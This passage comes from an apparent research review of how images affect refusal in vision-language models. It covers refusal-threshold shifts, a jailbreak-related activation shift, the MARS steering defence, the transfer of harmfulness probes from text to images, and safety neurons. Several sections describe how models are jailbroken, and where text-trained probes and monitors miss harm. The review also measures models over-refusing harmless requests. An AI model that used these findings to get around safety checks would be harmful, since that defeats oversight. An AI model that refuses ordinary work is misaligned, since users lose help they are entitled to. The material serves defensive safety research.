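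The direction of the shift probably depends more on training than on architecture. The two LLaVA models in the table share an architecture but shifted in opposite directions, as did the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers don't explain why a particular model becomes stricter or looser.

Unrelated photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from a single photograph and from the blank image correlated at 0.97. A smaller picture usually produced most of the effect too. The effect therefore seems to come from the presence of an image in the input, whatever it shows.

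An image also makes the input longer, which could have an effect on its own. To check this, the researchers replaced the image with neutral text of the same token length, placed before the request, in 15 of the settings with a clear shift. The text had a much smaller effect than the image in nine settings and the opposite effect in two. In the other four, including Gemma-3-12B, it moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further. Gemma-3-12B's stricter behaviour fits with D'Incà and colleagues' finding that images in Gemma 3 project onto the refusal direction, but added length alone could explain it in this test.

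*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text, which the blank-image researchers call incorrect. Both findings can be true, because the wording can have the larger effect while an image still changes many decisions. In the earlier test, refusal rates for most harmful requests were also close to the maximum, which left little room for an increase. Even in that test, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 85.6% to 95.6%.

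*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) found that adding an image lowered attack success in five proprietary frontier VLMs when the harmful text was encoded. Part of the drop came from a defence that runs only when a request includes an image, so the result may reflect the whole system more than the model's own threshold.

### Where the image affects refusal

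Four tests of the models' internals examined where a blank image has its effect. In the first, the image came after the request. Each position in these language models receives information only from earlier positions, so the image couldn't alter the activations at the request's own tokens. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order.

A harmfulness probe that reads the last token of the request will therefore give the same score with or without an image that comes later. A blank image in that position can't change the score, but the probe can't detect a harmful image there either.

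The second test kept the image tokens in the input but blocked later positions from attending to them. Adding the image had lowered MiMo-VL's refusal rate on harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%, and the block raised it to 96.0%. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the image had raised refusals of harmless requests from 46 to 82 out of 100, and the block reduced them to 55. The block removed part of the image's effect in both LLaVA models. In Kimi-VL, with only 100 requests, the change was unclear.

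Blocking attention in only the last nine of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers did not clearly change refusals, while blocking it in any earlier group of nine lowered them by 10 to 15 points. The image therefore affects later tokens in most of the network's layers. The results for LLaVA are harder to interpret because its image comes before the request, so the block also changes how the model processes the request.

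For the third test, the researchers used the refusal direction from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They measured how well the last-token activation's position along this direction predicted refusals of text-only requests, then used that relation to predict refusals with the image. The relation accounted for 56% of the rise in refusals in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 81% of the fall in LLaVA-Clean, but in MiMo-VL it predicted a fall about twice as large as the real one. In Kimi-VL-Instruct and LLaVA-Mixed, the image raised refusals of harmless requests by 19 and 15 points but hardly changed the activation's position along the direction, which shows that a direction learned from text can miss nearly all of an image's effect.

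The last test, run only on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, added the average change that a blank image makes to the last-token activation at layer 18 to the same activation for 100 harmless text requests. Refusals rose from 44 to 65. Subtracting that change from the activations for requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. This is good causal evidence that about half of the image's effect on refusals in this model passes through the last-token activation at that layer.

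*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared how ordinary images and jailbreak images shift activations in five VLMs. The average shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.75 at each of the 15 model layers tested. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the ordinary-image shift from requests with jailbreak images raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This agrees with the finding that much of an image's effect comes from its presence.

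However, Yin and colleagues used only harmful prompts that the models refused as text. Adding an image could lower the refusal rate but not raise it, so the experiment could not have shown a model becoming stricter with one. The size of their effect also depends on how refusals are counted. Their correction raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points across the layers when a list of phrases identified refusals, but by only 8 when a model judged the replies, because the judge already counted most of the uncorrected replies as refusals.

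None of these tests measured whether the image changes how harmful the request appears to the model. When the image comes after the request, the activations at the request tokens stay the same, but the model could still combine the request and the image into a new assessment at later positions. The blank-image paper makes no claim about this.

### The jailbreak-related shift

Wei and colleagues studied requests in which the text clearly states the harm and an image comes with it. They sorted the requests by outcome into refusals and jailbreaks, meaning harmful answers, and averaged the last-token activations of each group at every layer. The difference between the averages gives a jailbreak direction:

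d = (mean of jailbreaks − mean of refusals) / length of that difference.

For each request, they then measured how far adding the image moves the activation along d:

s = [h(text and image) − h(text alone)] · d.

This is the jailbreak-related shift. Unlike Zou and colleagues' method, the comparison removes only the image and keeps the text the same, so no alarming words disappear. It also uses a direction from refused to answered requests instead of one from harmful to harmless requests.

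Dividing s by the length of the whole image-induced shift gives the cosine between that shift and d, which can be compared across layers. In the middle and deep layers, the cosine was consistently larger for requests that got a harmful answer than for those the model refused. It was typically above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for ordinary harmless questions. The pattern appeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, and also when only the image conveyed the harm.

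The content of the image mattered too. Wei and colleagues added different amounts of noise to harmful pictures and found that clearer pictures produced larger shifts in LLaVA's middle and deep layers. At layer 19, the shift and the attack success rate rose together. In another test, they paired each harmful prompt with five different pictures, and the pictures more closely related to the text produced larger shifts and more successful attacks.

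This may be consistent with the finding that a photograph has about the same effect as a blank image, because the photographs in that study were unrelated to the requests. An image could have one effect by being present and a further effect when it supports the harmful request.

The method itself partly creates the link between the shift and attack success, because it derives the direction from requests already sorted by outcome. This is less of a concern because a direction from one dataset also works on others. The strongest evidence comes from interventions on LLaVA, using HADES and MM-SafetyBench images that combined a picture with rendered text. On HADES, removing half of the jailbreak-related shift lowered attack success from 84.9% to 46.2%, and removing all of it lowered the rate to 12.4%. Adding a typical jailbreak shift to requests from both datasets that the model had refused made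 it answer 79.9% of them harmfully. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, whether they were removed or added.

The resulting defence, JRS-Rem, compares the activation with and without the image and subtracts the part of the difference that lies along d, but only if the cosine exceeds 0.2. It usually leaves the activations of harmless requests unchanged, and LLaVA's score on MM-Vet fell only from 32.1 to 31.6. The defence was less effective when HADES conveyed the harm only through the image, reducing attack success from 67.0% to 35.3%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attack success on HADES was only 2.4% before the defence and 0.9% after it.

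### Whether the model still registers harm when it complies

Wei and colleagues conclude that LLaVA detects the harm in jailbreak requests but fails to refuse them. Their probes separated harmless, refused and jailbreak requests almost perfectly. They also examined the directions in which LLaVA's activations vary most. At layer 19, the first direction separated harmful from harmless requests, whether or not the model had answered, and the second separated refusals from jailbreaks.

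As with the probes, the text stated the harm, so this is good evidence that information about stated harm remains in the activations, but weak evidence about harm shown only in an image. A classifier can also detect information that doesn't affect the model's response.

The safety warnings in harmful answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Wei and colleagues counted phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in ordinary advice. They report the share of answers containing these phrases only for harmful requests, so there is no baseline. In their full example, the reminder that hacking is illegal comes after a complete set of instructions, so the model might have been responding to its own text rather than to the original request.

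*V-DEAL* (2026) tested whether six models could recognise the harmful intent of 300 videos, and 89.94% of the responses at least partly matched the reference description. These models are therefore unlikely to comply with harmful requests only because they can't recognise the harm. But a model that can identify harmful intent when tested on it may not do so when a user asks for help.

Jailbreaks also may not form a distinct internal state. The same three clusters could appear if activations had just one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Refused harmful requests would be high on both, answered harmful requests high only on harmfulness, and answered harmless requests low on both. These clusters leave out harmless requests that the model refuses, of which OR-Bench has many. If an image also moved those requests along the jailbreak direction, that direction would probably reflect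 refusal in general.

Wei and colleagues report that the jailbreak-related shift is close to zero for harmless inputs, which is evidence against an equal change for every request. However, their harmless inputs were mostly questions about the image itself. Removing the image from such a question also changes the activation in many other ways, and dividing by this large total change makes the cosine small even if s is not.

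### What each account predicts for a text probe

The three accounts predict different results for a harmfulness probe trained on text. The table lists predictions for the probe's ranking, measured by AUROC, separately from those for the threshold chosen on text.

| Account | Probe's ranking on requests with images | Probe's old threshold | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image lowers the harm signal | Stays intact if all requests move equally, gets worse if harmful ones move further | Misses harmful requests | Zou and colleagues tested a text probe, but replacing captions with images also removed harmful wording |
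| The image moves the refusal threshold | Stays intact | Still works if the probe reads only harm; if it also reads refusal, it misses harmful requests in looser models and flags harmless ones in stricter models | *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tested refusals and a refusal signal, but no harmfulness probe |
| The image moves the request into a separate state of compliance | Stays mostly intact | May miss answered requests if the probe also reads refusal | Wei and colleagues tested probes trained on requests with images, but no text-trained probe |

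Probe position matters for all three, because a probe at the final input token may partly detect whether the model is about to refuse.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained harmfulness probes on eight text-based chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data was harmless, but it raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions.

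At the last token of the request, the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. At the final input token, AUROC was still at least 0.981, but in the versions with weakened refusal the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. The scores of harmless requests hardly changed. Among harmful requests, the scores of those that a model answered had moved furthest towards "harmless".

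Zou and colleagues' probe read the final token, so part of what they interpreted as a weaker harm signal could be a weaker refusal signal. That may not explain everything, because the rough estimate from their published rates was an AUROC of 0.79 on images, well below anything Cao and colleagues found. The harmful requests in Zou and colleagues' study had also lost the wording of the captions, so weak recognition of the pictures could account for the rest. The comparison is only suggestive, because Cao and colleagues studied newer models whose probes separated the two classes almost perfectly to begin with.

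Researchers could run the same test on VLMs fairly easily. They would train a probe on text, freeze it, and compare its scores on identical requests with and without a blank image, using one model that the image makes stricter and one that it makes looser. The image would have to come before the request, or it couldn't change the scores at the request's last token. If those scores stayed the same while the scores at the prompt's final token moved in opposite directions in the two models, that would strongly support the refusal-threshold account. If the scores fell at both positions, a weaker harm signal would be the more likely explanation.

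Researchers could also ask the model whether the request could cause harm, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* did for text. If an image changed refusals but not these answers, it would probably be affecting the decision to refuse rather than the assessment of harm.

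## Re-centring image activations so that the text direction works

If even a blank image shifts a model's activations, one way to make a text-trained direction work on images is to measure that shift and subtract it. D'Incà and colleagues tried this in June 2026 with a refusal direction computed from text alone. They made five open VLMs refuse many more unsafe images without using any labelled images. This is the strongest evidence so far that a text direction carries over to images. But they measured how well the direction steers a model towards refusal, and a direction that does this well may not be good at detecting harmful content.

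### A refusal direction from text alone

The direction comes from 100 harmful instructions in the dataset MaliciousInstruct and 100 ordinary ones in Alpaca. It is again a difference of means: the average last-token activation of the harmful instructions that the model refused, minus that of the ordinary ones that it answered. At each layer, D'Incà and colleagues scaled this direction, d, to length 1 and tried it in a simple steering rule:

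h_new = h + α (h · d) d.

With α = 1, the rule doubles the activation's component along d. This moves each input further in the direction it already leans, whether towards refusal or towards answering.

For the first test, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL 3.5 8B captioned images from ViSU. This dataset, introduced in *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023), pairs safe and unsafe images and covers 20 categories such as violence, nudity and drug use. In most layers, steering made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones, so the effect of the text direction depended on something in the images. But the models also refused many safe images, and Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10. Raising α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL refuse more safe and unsafe images. In Gemma 3, safety was already getting worse at α = 2.

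### The separation score

To find out why safe images triggered refusals, D'Incà and colleagues measured how well the direction distinguishes the two kinds of image. Their separation score at a layer is

Sep = mean cos(h, d) for unsafe images − mean cos(h, d) for safe images.

A score of 0 means that, on average, safe and unsafe images point equally towards refusal. Without correction, the score was low in all three models and close to zero in Gemma 3, where safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction. The steering rule amplifies whatever lies along d, so it pushed both kinds of image towards refusal.

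This is the opposite of what Zou and colleagues found in LLaVA, where images moved activations towards "safe". But in both cases, the image shifts activations along the direction in a way that has little to do with what the image shows.

### Subtracting the average neutral image

The correction estimates this added component from images without meaningful content:

1. Make a set of randomly coloured images. The main experiments match a set of 128.
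2. Run them through the model and record the last-token activation for each one at the chosen layer.
3. Average these activations to get a neutral mean, μ.
4. For a new request, compute the centred activation h_c = h − μ.
5. Project the result onto the text direction by computing h_c · d.

Plain coloured images are easy to make and contain nothing harmful, so subtracting their average activation is unlikely to remove the signal of harm itself. Subtracting the average for real photographs of weapons, for example, could remove it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports that blank images and unrelated photographs shift refusals in the same way, which gives some support to using blank images in place of photographs.

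The estimate needs few images. Under the full method, Qwen3-VL refused 77.8% of unsafe ViSU images when the estimate used eight images and 78.5% when it used 128. Molmo2 was the most sensitive of the five models to this number, refusing 63.7% with eight images and 68.1% with 128.

After centring, the separation score rose in all three models. In a two-dimensional plot of Gemma 3's activations, unsafe images moved towards the refused texts and safe images towards the answered ones.

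### Why a higher separation score need not mean a better probe

Centring shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount, since w · (h − μ) = w · h − w · μ. This changes the best threshold but not the AUROC. The separation score behaves differently because a cosine also divides by the activation's length, which centring changes by a different amount for each activation.

An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows the difference. The first number is the position along d, and the second covers everything else. The neutral mean is (12, 16).

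| Invented image | Activation | Projection, before → after centring | Cosine with d, before → after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (11, 17) | 11 → −1 | 0.54 → −0.71 |
| Harmful A | (13, 17) | 13 → +1 | 0.61 → +0.71 |
| Harmful B | (13, 25) | 13 → +1 | 0.46 → +0.11 |

The harmful images project 2 units further than the harmless one before and after centring. A probe with a threshold of 0 would flag all three images before centring and only the harmful ones after it, but moving the threshold to 12 without centring would have had the same effect.

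Centring raises the separation score from −0.01 to 1.12. Before centring, harmful image B has a lower cosine than the harmless image because its activation has a large component in a direction unrelated to refusal. A probe can therefore rank every image correctly even when the separation score is near zero, so the rise after centring doesn't show that the ranking improved. The score also compares only averages, so it doesn't measure how much the two groups overlap.

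Centring can still matter a great deal in practice. In Gemma 3, a monitor with a threshold chosen on text might flag nearly every image, and centring with a few coloured images could correct most of this error without labelled data.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* shows both an offset and a poor ranking in real data, although the transfer was between two image benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, and not from text to images. The researchers set the threshold of each probe for a 5% false-alarm rate on one benchmark and then applied it to the other. The false-alarm rate reached as much as 79.5%. Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new benchmark brought it to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 combinations of model, layer and direction of transfer. (These were the same examples that set the threshold, so a rate near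 5% was to be expected.)

But the transferred probes still had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.67, while probes trained on the new benchmark reached 0.80 to 0.98. At the corrected thresholds, the transferred probes caught an average of 6% to 14% of harmful requests, depending on the model and direction of transfer. Choosing the threshold using the test labels hardly improved this. Re-centring would also have failed here, because the probes separated harmful from harmless requests so poorly.

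### How MARS decides when to steer

D'Incà and colleagues built the correction into a method called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It works at one layer, needs no training, and uses a gate to select which inputs to steer.

The gate uses the centred projection, p = h_c · d. MARS changes the activation only if p is positive, pushing it towards refusal by a distance r. This is the distance from h_c to the centred average for refused texts or the centred average for answered texts, whichever is nearer. This choice of r is meant to avoid pushing the activation further than the nearest region that the text examples cover.

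In the paper's notation, the steering vector is s = max(0, p) d and its multiplier is α = r / (‖s‖ + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a positive p, the length of s is p, so p cancels almost exactly:

h_new = h + αs ≈ h + r d.

An image that barely passes the gate therefore gets a full push, as does one that passes easily. This makes the gate equivalent to a linear probe that outputs yes or no and uses the average score of the coloured images as its threshold. MARS also adds the push to the original activation, not the centred one, so later layers still receive the component that the image added.

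The distance r is a rough guide to how large a push is safe, because it includes differences in every direction, most of which have nothing to do with refusal. An activation that is close to the text averages along d but far from them in other directions would get a large push along d.

MARS chooses its layer with three scores, all computed without unsafe images. The validation texts are 100 harmful instructions from another dataset, HarmBench, and 100 instructions from Alpaca.

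- The consistency score is the cosine between the original refusal direction and one computed from the validation texts.
- The separability score is the accuracy of classifying each validation text by whether its activation is nearer to the average for refused or for answered texts.
- The margin score measures how far harmless validation texts lie on the "answer" side of the midpoint between those averages.

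MARS rescales each score to the same range across layers, adds the scores and picks the layer with the highest total. It chose layer 26 in Gemma 3, 23 in Qwen3-VL and 25 in InternVL 3.5. Each is five to seven layers away from the layer where the simple steering rule produced the most refusals of unsafe images.

Steering worked better at a single layer. When D'Incà and colleagues steered every layer, the refusal rate for unsafe images fell below 1% in Gemma 3 and Molmo2. InternVL still refused 75.5%, but its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, fell from 36.5% to 18.0%.

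### Refusals with and without centring

The table gives refusal rates on ViSU, where the task was to caption each image.

| Model | No steering, safe / unsafe | MARS, safe / unsafe | MARS without centring, safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 1.3% / 43.3% | 4.0% / 26.4% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 7.3% / 68.1% | 99.2% / 97.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 10.3% / 70.4% | 63.9% / 72.8% |
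| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 2.2% / 78.5% | 14.8% / 97.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 0.6% / 51.1% | 5.3% / 66.4% |

MARS raised refusals of unsafe images in every model while keeping refusals of safe ones at about 10% or less. Without centring, Molmo2 refused nearly everything, including 99.2% of safe images.

Steering directions taken from text don't automatically work on images. AdaSteer, a method that also takes its directions from text, raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on unsafe images only from 14.2% to 18.6%. SASA, a defence trained on multimodal safety data, raised it to 20.1%. With SASA, Gemma 3 refused 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones.

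In Qwen3-VL, centring seems mainly to have raised the threshold for refusal. It cut refusals of safe images from 14.8% to 2.2%, but also of unsafe images from 97.9% to 78.5%. Sensitivity, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, was about 3.1 without centring and 2.8 with it. Someone who cared most about catching unsafe images might prefer the uncentred version, which had the same accuracy on MMMU-Pro. The other models gained more from centring, although their results are harder to interpret because centring also changes the size of the push.

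MARS also increased refusals on HADES. D'Incà and colleagues replaced the benchmark's explicit harmful instructions with a neutral request to explain how to perform the activity in the image. This change alone cut Molmo2's refusal rate from 89.4% to 17.2% and Qwen3-VL's from 94.7% to 62.0%. The next table gives results with the neutral request. The safety score is the share of replies that Llama Guard judged safe, and these can include replies that aren't refusals.

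| Model | HADES refusals, no steering → MARS | HADES safety score, no steering → MARS | MMMU accuracy, no steering → MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.9% → 59.2% | 37.4% → 82.1% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 17.2% → 95.8% | 41.0% → 97.6% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 16.7% → 88.3% | 62.6% → 79.8% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% → 98.3% | 92.0% → 99.6% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.3% → 99.5% | 91.2% → 99.8% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

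An appendix table lists Molmo2's refusal rate with MARS as 92.0% instead of 95.8%, which doesn't change the conclusion. HADES contains only harmful requests, so these results don't measure false alarms. The refusal measure also relies on set phrases such as "I'm sorry", which pushing activations along a refusal direction is especially likely to produce. The safety scores provide some evidence that the replies changed in substance.

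MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images, tests whether steering damages ordinary use. Four models kept their accuracy, but Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points, a quarter of its score, and fell from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues call this modest over-refusal. When captioning the everyday photographs in ViSU, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the safe ones, so a low false-alarm rate on that task doesn't guarantee one on exam questions. This is possibly because the last-token activation also reflects the text of the request, so re-centring with a mean that suits one kind of prompt may leave an offset on another.

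Results were less consistent on video. On Video-SafetyBench, which pairs unsafe videos with innocuous prompts, MARS raised refusals from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. A text direction that works well on images can therefore work poorly on video in the same model.

MARS also helped LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose safety training is weak. The model refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, so the direction came from few refusals. MARS still raised its refusal rate from near zero by 28.1 points on unsafe ViSU images and 32.1 points on HADES.

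### What the refusals reveal about detection

Steering can make a model refuse without detecting whether an image is harmful. A constant push towards refusal would make it refuse safe and unsafe images alike, much as Gemma 3 did at layer 10. MARS's selectivity is more informative than its refusals alone, because its gate depends on the projection.

Because the models generated text deterministically and MARS changes nothing when the gate stays closed, any new refusal requires an open gate. In Qwen3-VL, refusals of unsafe images rose by 64.3 points, so the gate must have opened for at least 64.3% of those images. Without steering, the model would have captioned the newly refused images. Their activations were further towards refusal than those of coloured images, but not far enough for the model to refuse. The gate therefore does more than detect the decision the model was about to make.

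The results for safe images are harder to interpret. Only 2.2% ended in a refusal, but the gate may have opened for many more without the push changing the reply. Results from Gemma 3 suggest that this can happen. Without centring, the activations for both safe and unsafe images leaned towards refusal, so the gate probably opened for most of them, yet the model refused only 4.0% of safe and 26.4% of unsafe images. Its accuracy on MMMU-Pro also fell from 26.5% to 17.2%, so the pushes did affect its answers.

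The Molmo2 results allow a better estimate, which is not in the paper. Without centring, almost every image ended in a refusal, which suggests that a push nearly always causes a refusal in this model. If that also holds with centring, the refusal rates are close to how often the gate opened, which would be for about 68% of unsafe images and 7% of safe ones. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread, the text direction would then have an AUROC of about 0.91 on these images. That is much higher than the rough estimate of 0.79 for Zou and colleagues' text probe in LLaVA, although the models, images and kinds of direction all differ.

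ViSU's safe and unsafe images differ in origin as well as in harm, which is a reason for caution. According to Poppi and colleagues, the safe images are photographs from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. For the unsafe images, they had a language model rewrite each caption to make it unsafe, then gave the new caption to an image generator. The refusal direction comes only from text, so it can't have been fitted to detect generated images, and the problem is smaller than it would be for a probe trained on ViSU. But generated images might still shift activations along d. Running the original, safe captions through the same generator would give a fairer comparison.

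ViSU's labels are also imperfect. GPT-3.5 classed only 79.1% of the sentences labelled unsafe as inappropriate, and some of the images generated from the rest may not warrant a refusal.

A direct test of detection would compute h · d for safe and unsafe images of the same origin and report the AUROC at each layer, without steering. Centring would not change the AUROC. Because d is a refusal direction, even a high AUROC would not show whether d tracks harm itself. ShiftDC doesn't answer the question either, because the separation it reports may come from the caption.

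### The best direction for reading may not be the best for steering

There is a statistical reason to treat detection and steering separately. A probe works best when it avoids directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, while a steering vector is meant to move an activation from one class towards the other.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these jobs in three text models. Starting from the difference between class means, Δμ, they built a family of directions

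w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ describes how activations vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation. A very large λ gives back the plain difference of means, which is the kind of direction that MARS uses.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had a moderate λ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best directions for steering were always closer to the difference of means. On truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when both were set to disturb unrelated text equally.

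If harm behaves similarly, a refusal direction that steers well could be a mediocre probe, and a better text probe might exist at the same layer. It is less clear whether that probe would also transfer to images, because its correction relies on how text activations vary, and image activations may vary differently.

### Reading emotion and changing it at different layers

The best layer may differ too. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using three models that accept text, audio and images. They studied emotion rather than harm, with 25 examples of each of five emotions in each format.

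Their probes first whiten the activations, which means subtracting the average, scaling every feature to the same spread and removing correlations between features. In the raw activations, one or two directions of large variation hid the emotions, and a classifier that picked the nearest class average was right only 24–40% of the time. After whitening, its accuracy exceeded 90%. Part of this large improvement may be overfitting, since there were only 125 examples per format and the main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions.

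Unlike re-centring, whitening changes the relative weight of different directions. Taking the difference of means after whitening is roughly equivalent to using Sadeghi and Becker's corrected direction on the original activations, so it can change how the images are ranked.

Wang and colleagues fitted the whitening separately for each source format, then applied the whitening and the probe unchanged to the target format. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe trained on images identified the emotion of texts with 56.8% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. This method didn't use the average activation for text, so some of the signal carried over without a correction for the offset between formats. But transfer was strongest towards text, and a harmfulness probe trained on text has to transfer from text to images, where transfer was above chance but weaker. The probes also used activations averaged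 over all tokens instead of the last token's activation.

To find the best layer for steering, Wang and colleagues added an emotion direction to one layer at a time and had a classifier score the emotion of the generated text. The table compares the best layer for steering with the best layer for probing, counting layers from 0.

| Model (layers) | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
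|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28) | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32) | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36) | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best layer for probing and the best layer for steering were 7 to 10 layers apart in every model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the best layer for probing was the last one. Information about emotion may be easy to read there, but no later layers remain to process a change. Adding the joy direction at that layer had no more effect than adding a random one.

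The headline result, that steering in the middle-to-late layers is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer, overstates the difference because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. With one layer in each case, the ratio was about 7, and the 95% confidence interval for the larger effect just included zero. The correlations in the table are all positive, so layers that are better for probing tend to be somewhat better for steering too. In MiniCPM, even steering at four layers had no clear effect on joy, so we can conclude little from which layer was best for steering it.

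Wang and colleagues mention that in a preliminary safety test, steering at middle-to-late layers also worked better than steering at the best layer for probing, but they give no figures and treat the result only as a hint.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a closer match between reading and steering. They ranked layers in three text models by how well examples separated along the difference of means. On multiple-choice tests of five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%. They measured separation using the same direction and token position as the steering vector, whereas Wang and colleagues probed and steered with different directions. This may explain part of the disagreement.

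*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) measured how probe accuracy and steering benefit correlate across layers in speech models. The rank correlation was 0.64 for speaker age in one model, but almost exactly zero for speaker sex or gender in another.

MARS picks its steering layer largely by how well that layer separates harmful from harmless text, so it relies on some link between reading harmfulness at a layer and steering there. In most of the models, steering at the chosen layer produced large gains in refusals. That layer may not be the best one for a probe on images, because D'Incà and colleagues selected it on text and judged the outcome by refusals.

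## Safety neurons and the number of directions that carry visual harm

D'Incà and colleagues used a single direction to make models refuse many more unsafe images. This could only work if a good part of the harm in those images lies along that direction. However, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, published in August 2026, studied ten open VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that refusals of harmful text depend on a small set of neurons and about 5 directions, while refusals of harmful images involve at least 50 directions and almost no identifiable neurons. If so, a probe that reads one direction could miss much of the harm in images.

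### Isolating the image

Safety tests often pair a harmful image with a harmful question, so a refusal could be a response to either. The researchers built two datasets to separate the two causes. They used one, VISAFE-DETECT, to search for neurons. It pairs 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images with the same text, which describes the image as showing an activity and instructs the model to "List steps in detail to perform this activity". Because the text is constant, any difference in the response must come from the image.

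The images differ in more than harm, though. BeaverTails-V, a set of mostly real photographs, supplied 82.5% of the harmful images, while the safe ones came from COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. Harmful images also had to score at least 4 out of 5 for how well they suited the request, but safe images only had to be harmless. So many of the safe images may not show an activity with steps, and a method that separates the two groups could partly be detecting that difference.

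VISAFE-EVAL tests behaviour by combining 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions, including no image, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture and three styles of rendered text. Each combination is tested with the harmful request itself, the neutral request for steps, and an unrelated harmless question. The researchers kept only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This gave them plenty of refusals to study, but it also biases any comparison with images in favour of text.

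### What the refusal rates show

Under the neutral request, the models refused 10% to 93% of harmful pictures and 62% to 100% of images that showed the harmful request as text. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the rendered text. The researchers take this as a sign that images trigger refusals mainly by conveying harmful words. But the difference may instead reflect how explicit the harm is, because rendered text states the whole request and a picture may leave out much of it. Most of the pictures come from MM-SafetyBench, which includes abstract harms, such as fraud, that are hard to draw.

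The paper also gives no refusal rate for harmless photographs under the neutral request. A photograph of a parked car has no steps to list, so the model might give a generic non-answer, which the judge is instructed to count as a refusal. Some of the refusals counted for harmful pictures could also be non-answers of this kind.

Low refusal rates are harder to interpret when a harmful picture accompanies an unrelated harmless question, because answering the question does no harm. For example, someone might attach a picture of a weapon and ask for a pasta recipe. The models refused 3.5% to 41.6% of requests of this kind. The paper presents the low rates as evidence that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusal, but it also scores refusals in this condition as over-refusal.

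Many of these refusals may have little to do with harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of harmless questions when they came with a harmful picture and 18.4% when they came with a harmless photograph. Gemma-4-31B refused 17.4% and 19.2%, respectively. Qwen3-VL-32B's refusals did depend on the content of the picture, since it refused 24.8% with harmful pictures and 8.8% with harmless ones.

The researchers conclude from their full results that refusal depends mainly on the text, but *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* disputes this.

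### The search for safety neurons

A "neuron" here is one number inside the language model, read at the last input token. It may be a channel in the output of an attention layer or in the feed-forward block (MLP) that follows it. Each model has about a million candidates, which the researchers narrowed down in three stages:

1. **Probe.** They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful inputs that the model refused from safe inputs that it answered. They kept the neurons whose values differed most between the two groups and ranked them for the next stage, which tested up to 500.
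2. **Patch.** They replaced one neuron's value with its average over safe inputs and measured how much less likely the model was to begin its reply with a refusal.
3. **Repeat.** They held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and searched again, for up to three rounds, because other neurons can take over when the first ones stop contributing.

To confirm a neuron, they compared its effect with the effects of 300 control neurons:

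Z = (average effect of the neuron − average effect of the controls) / standard deviation among the controls.

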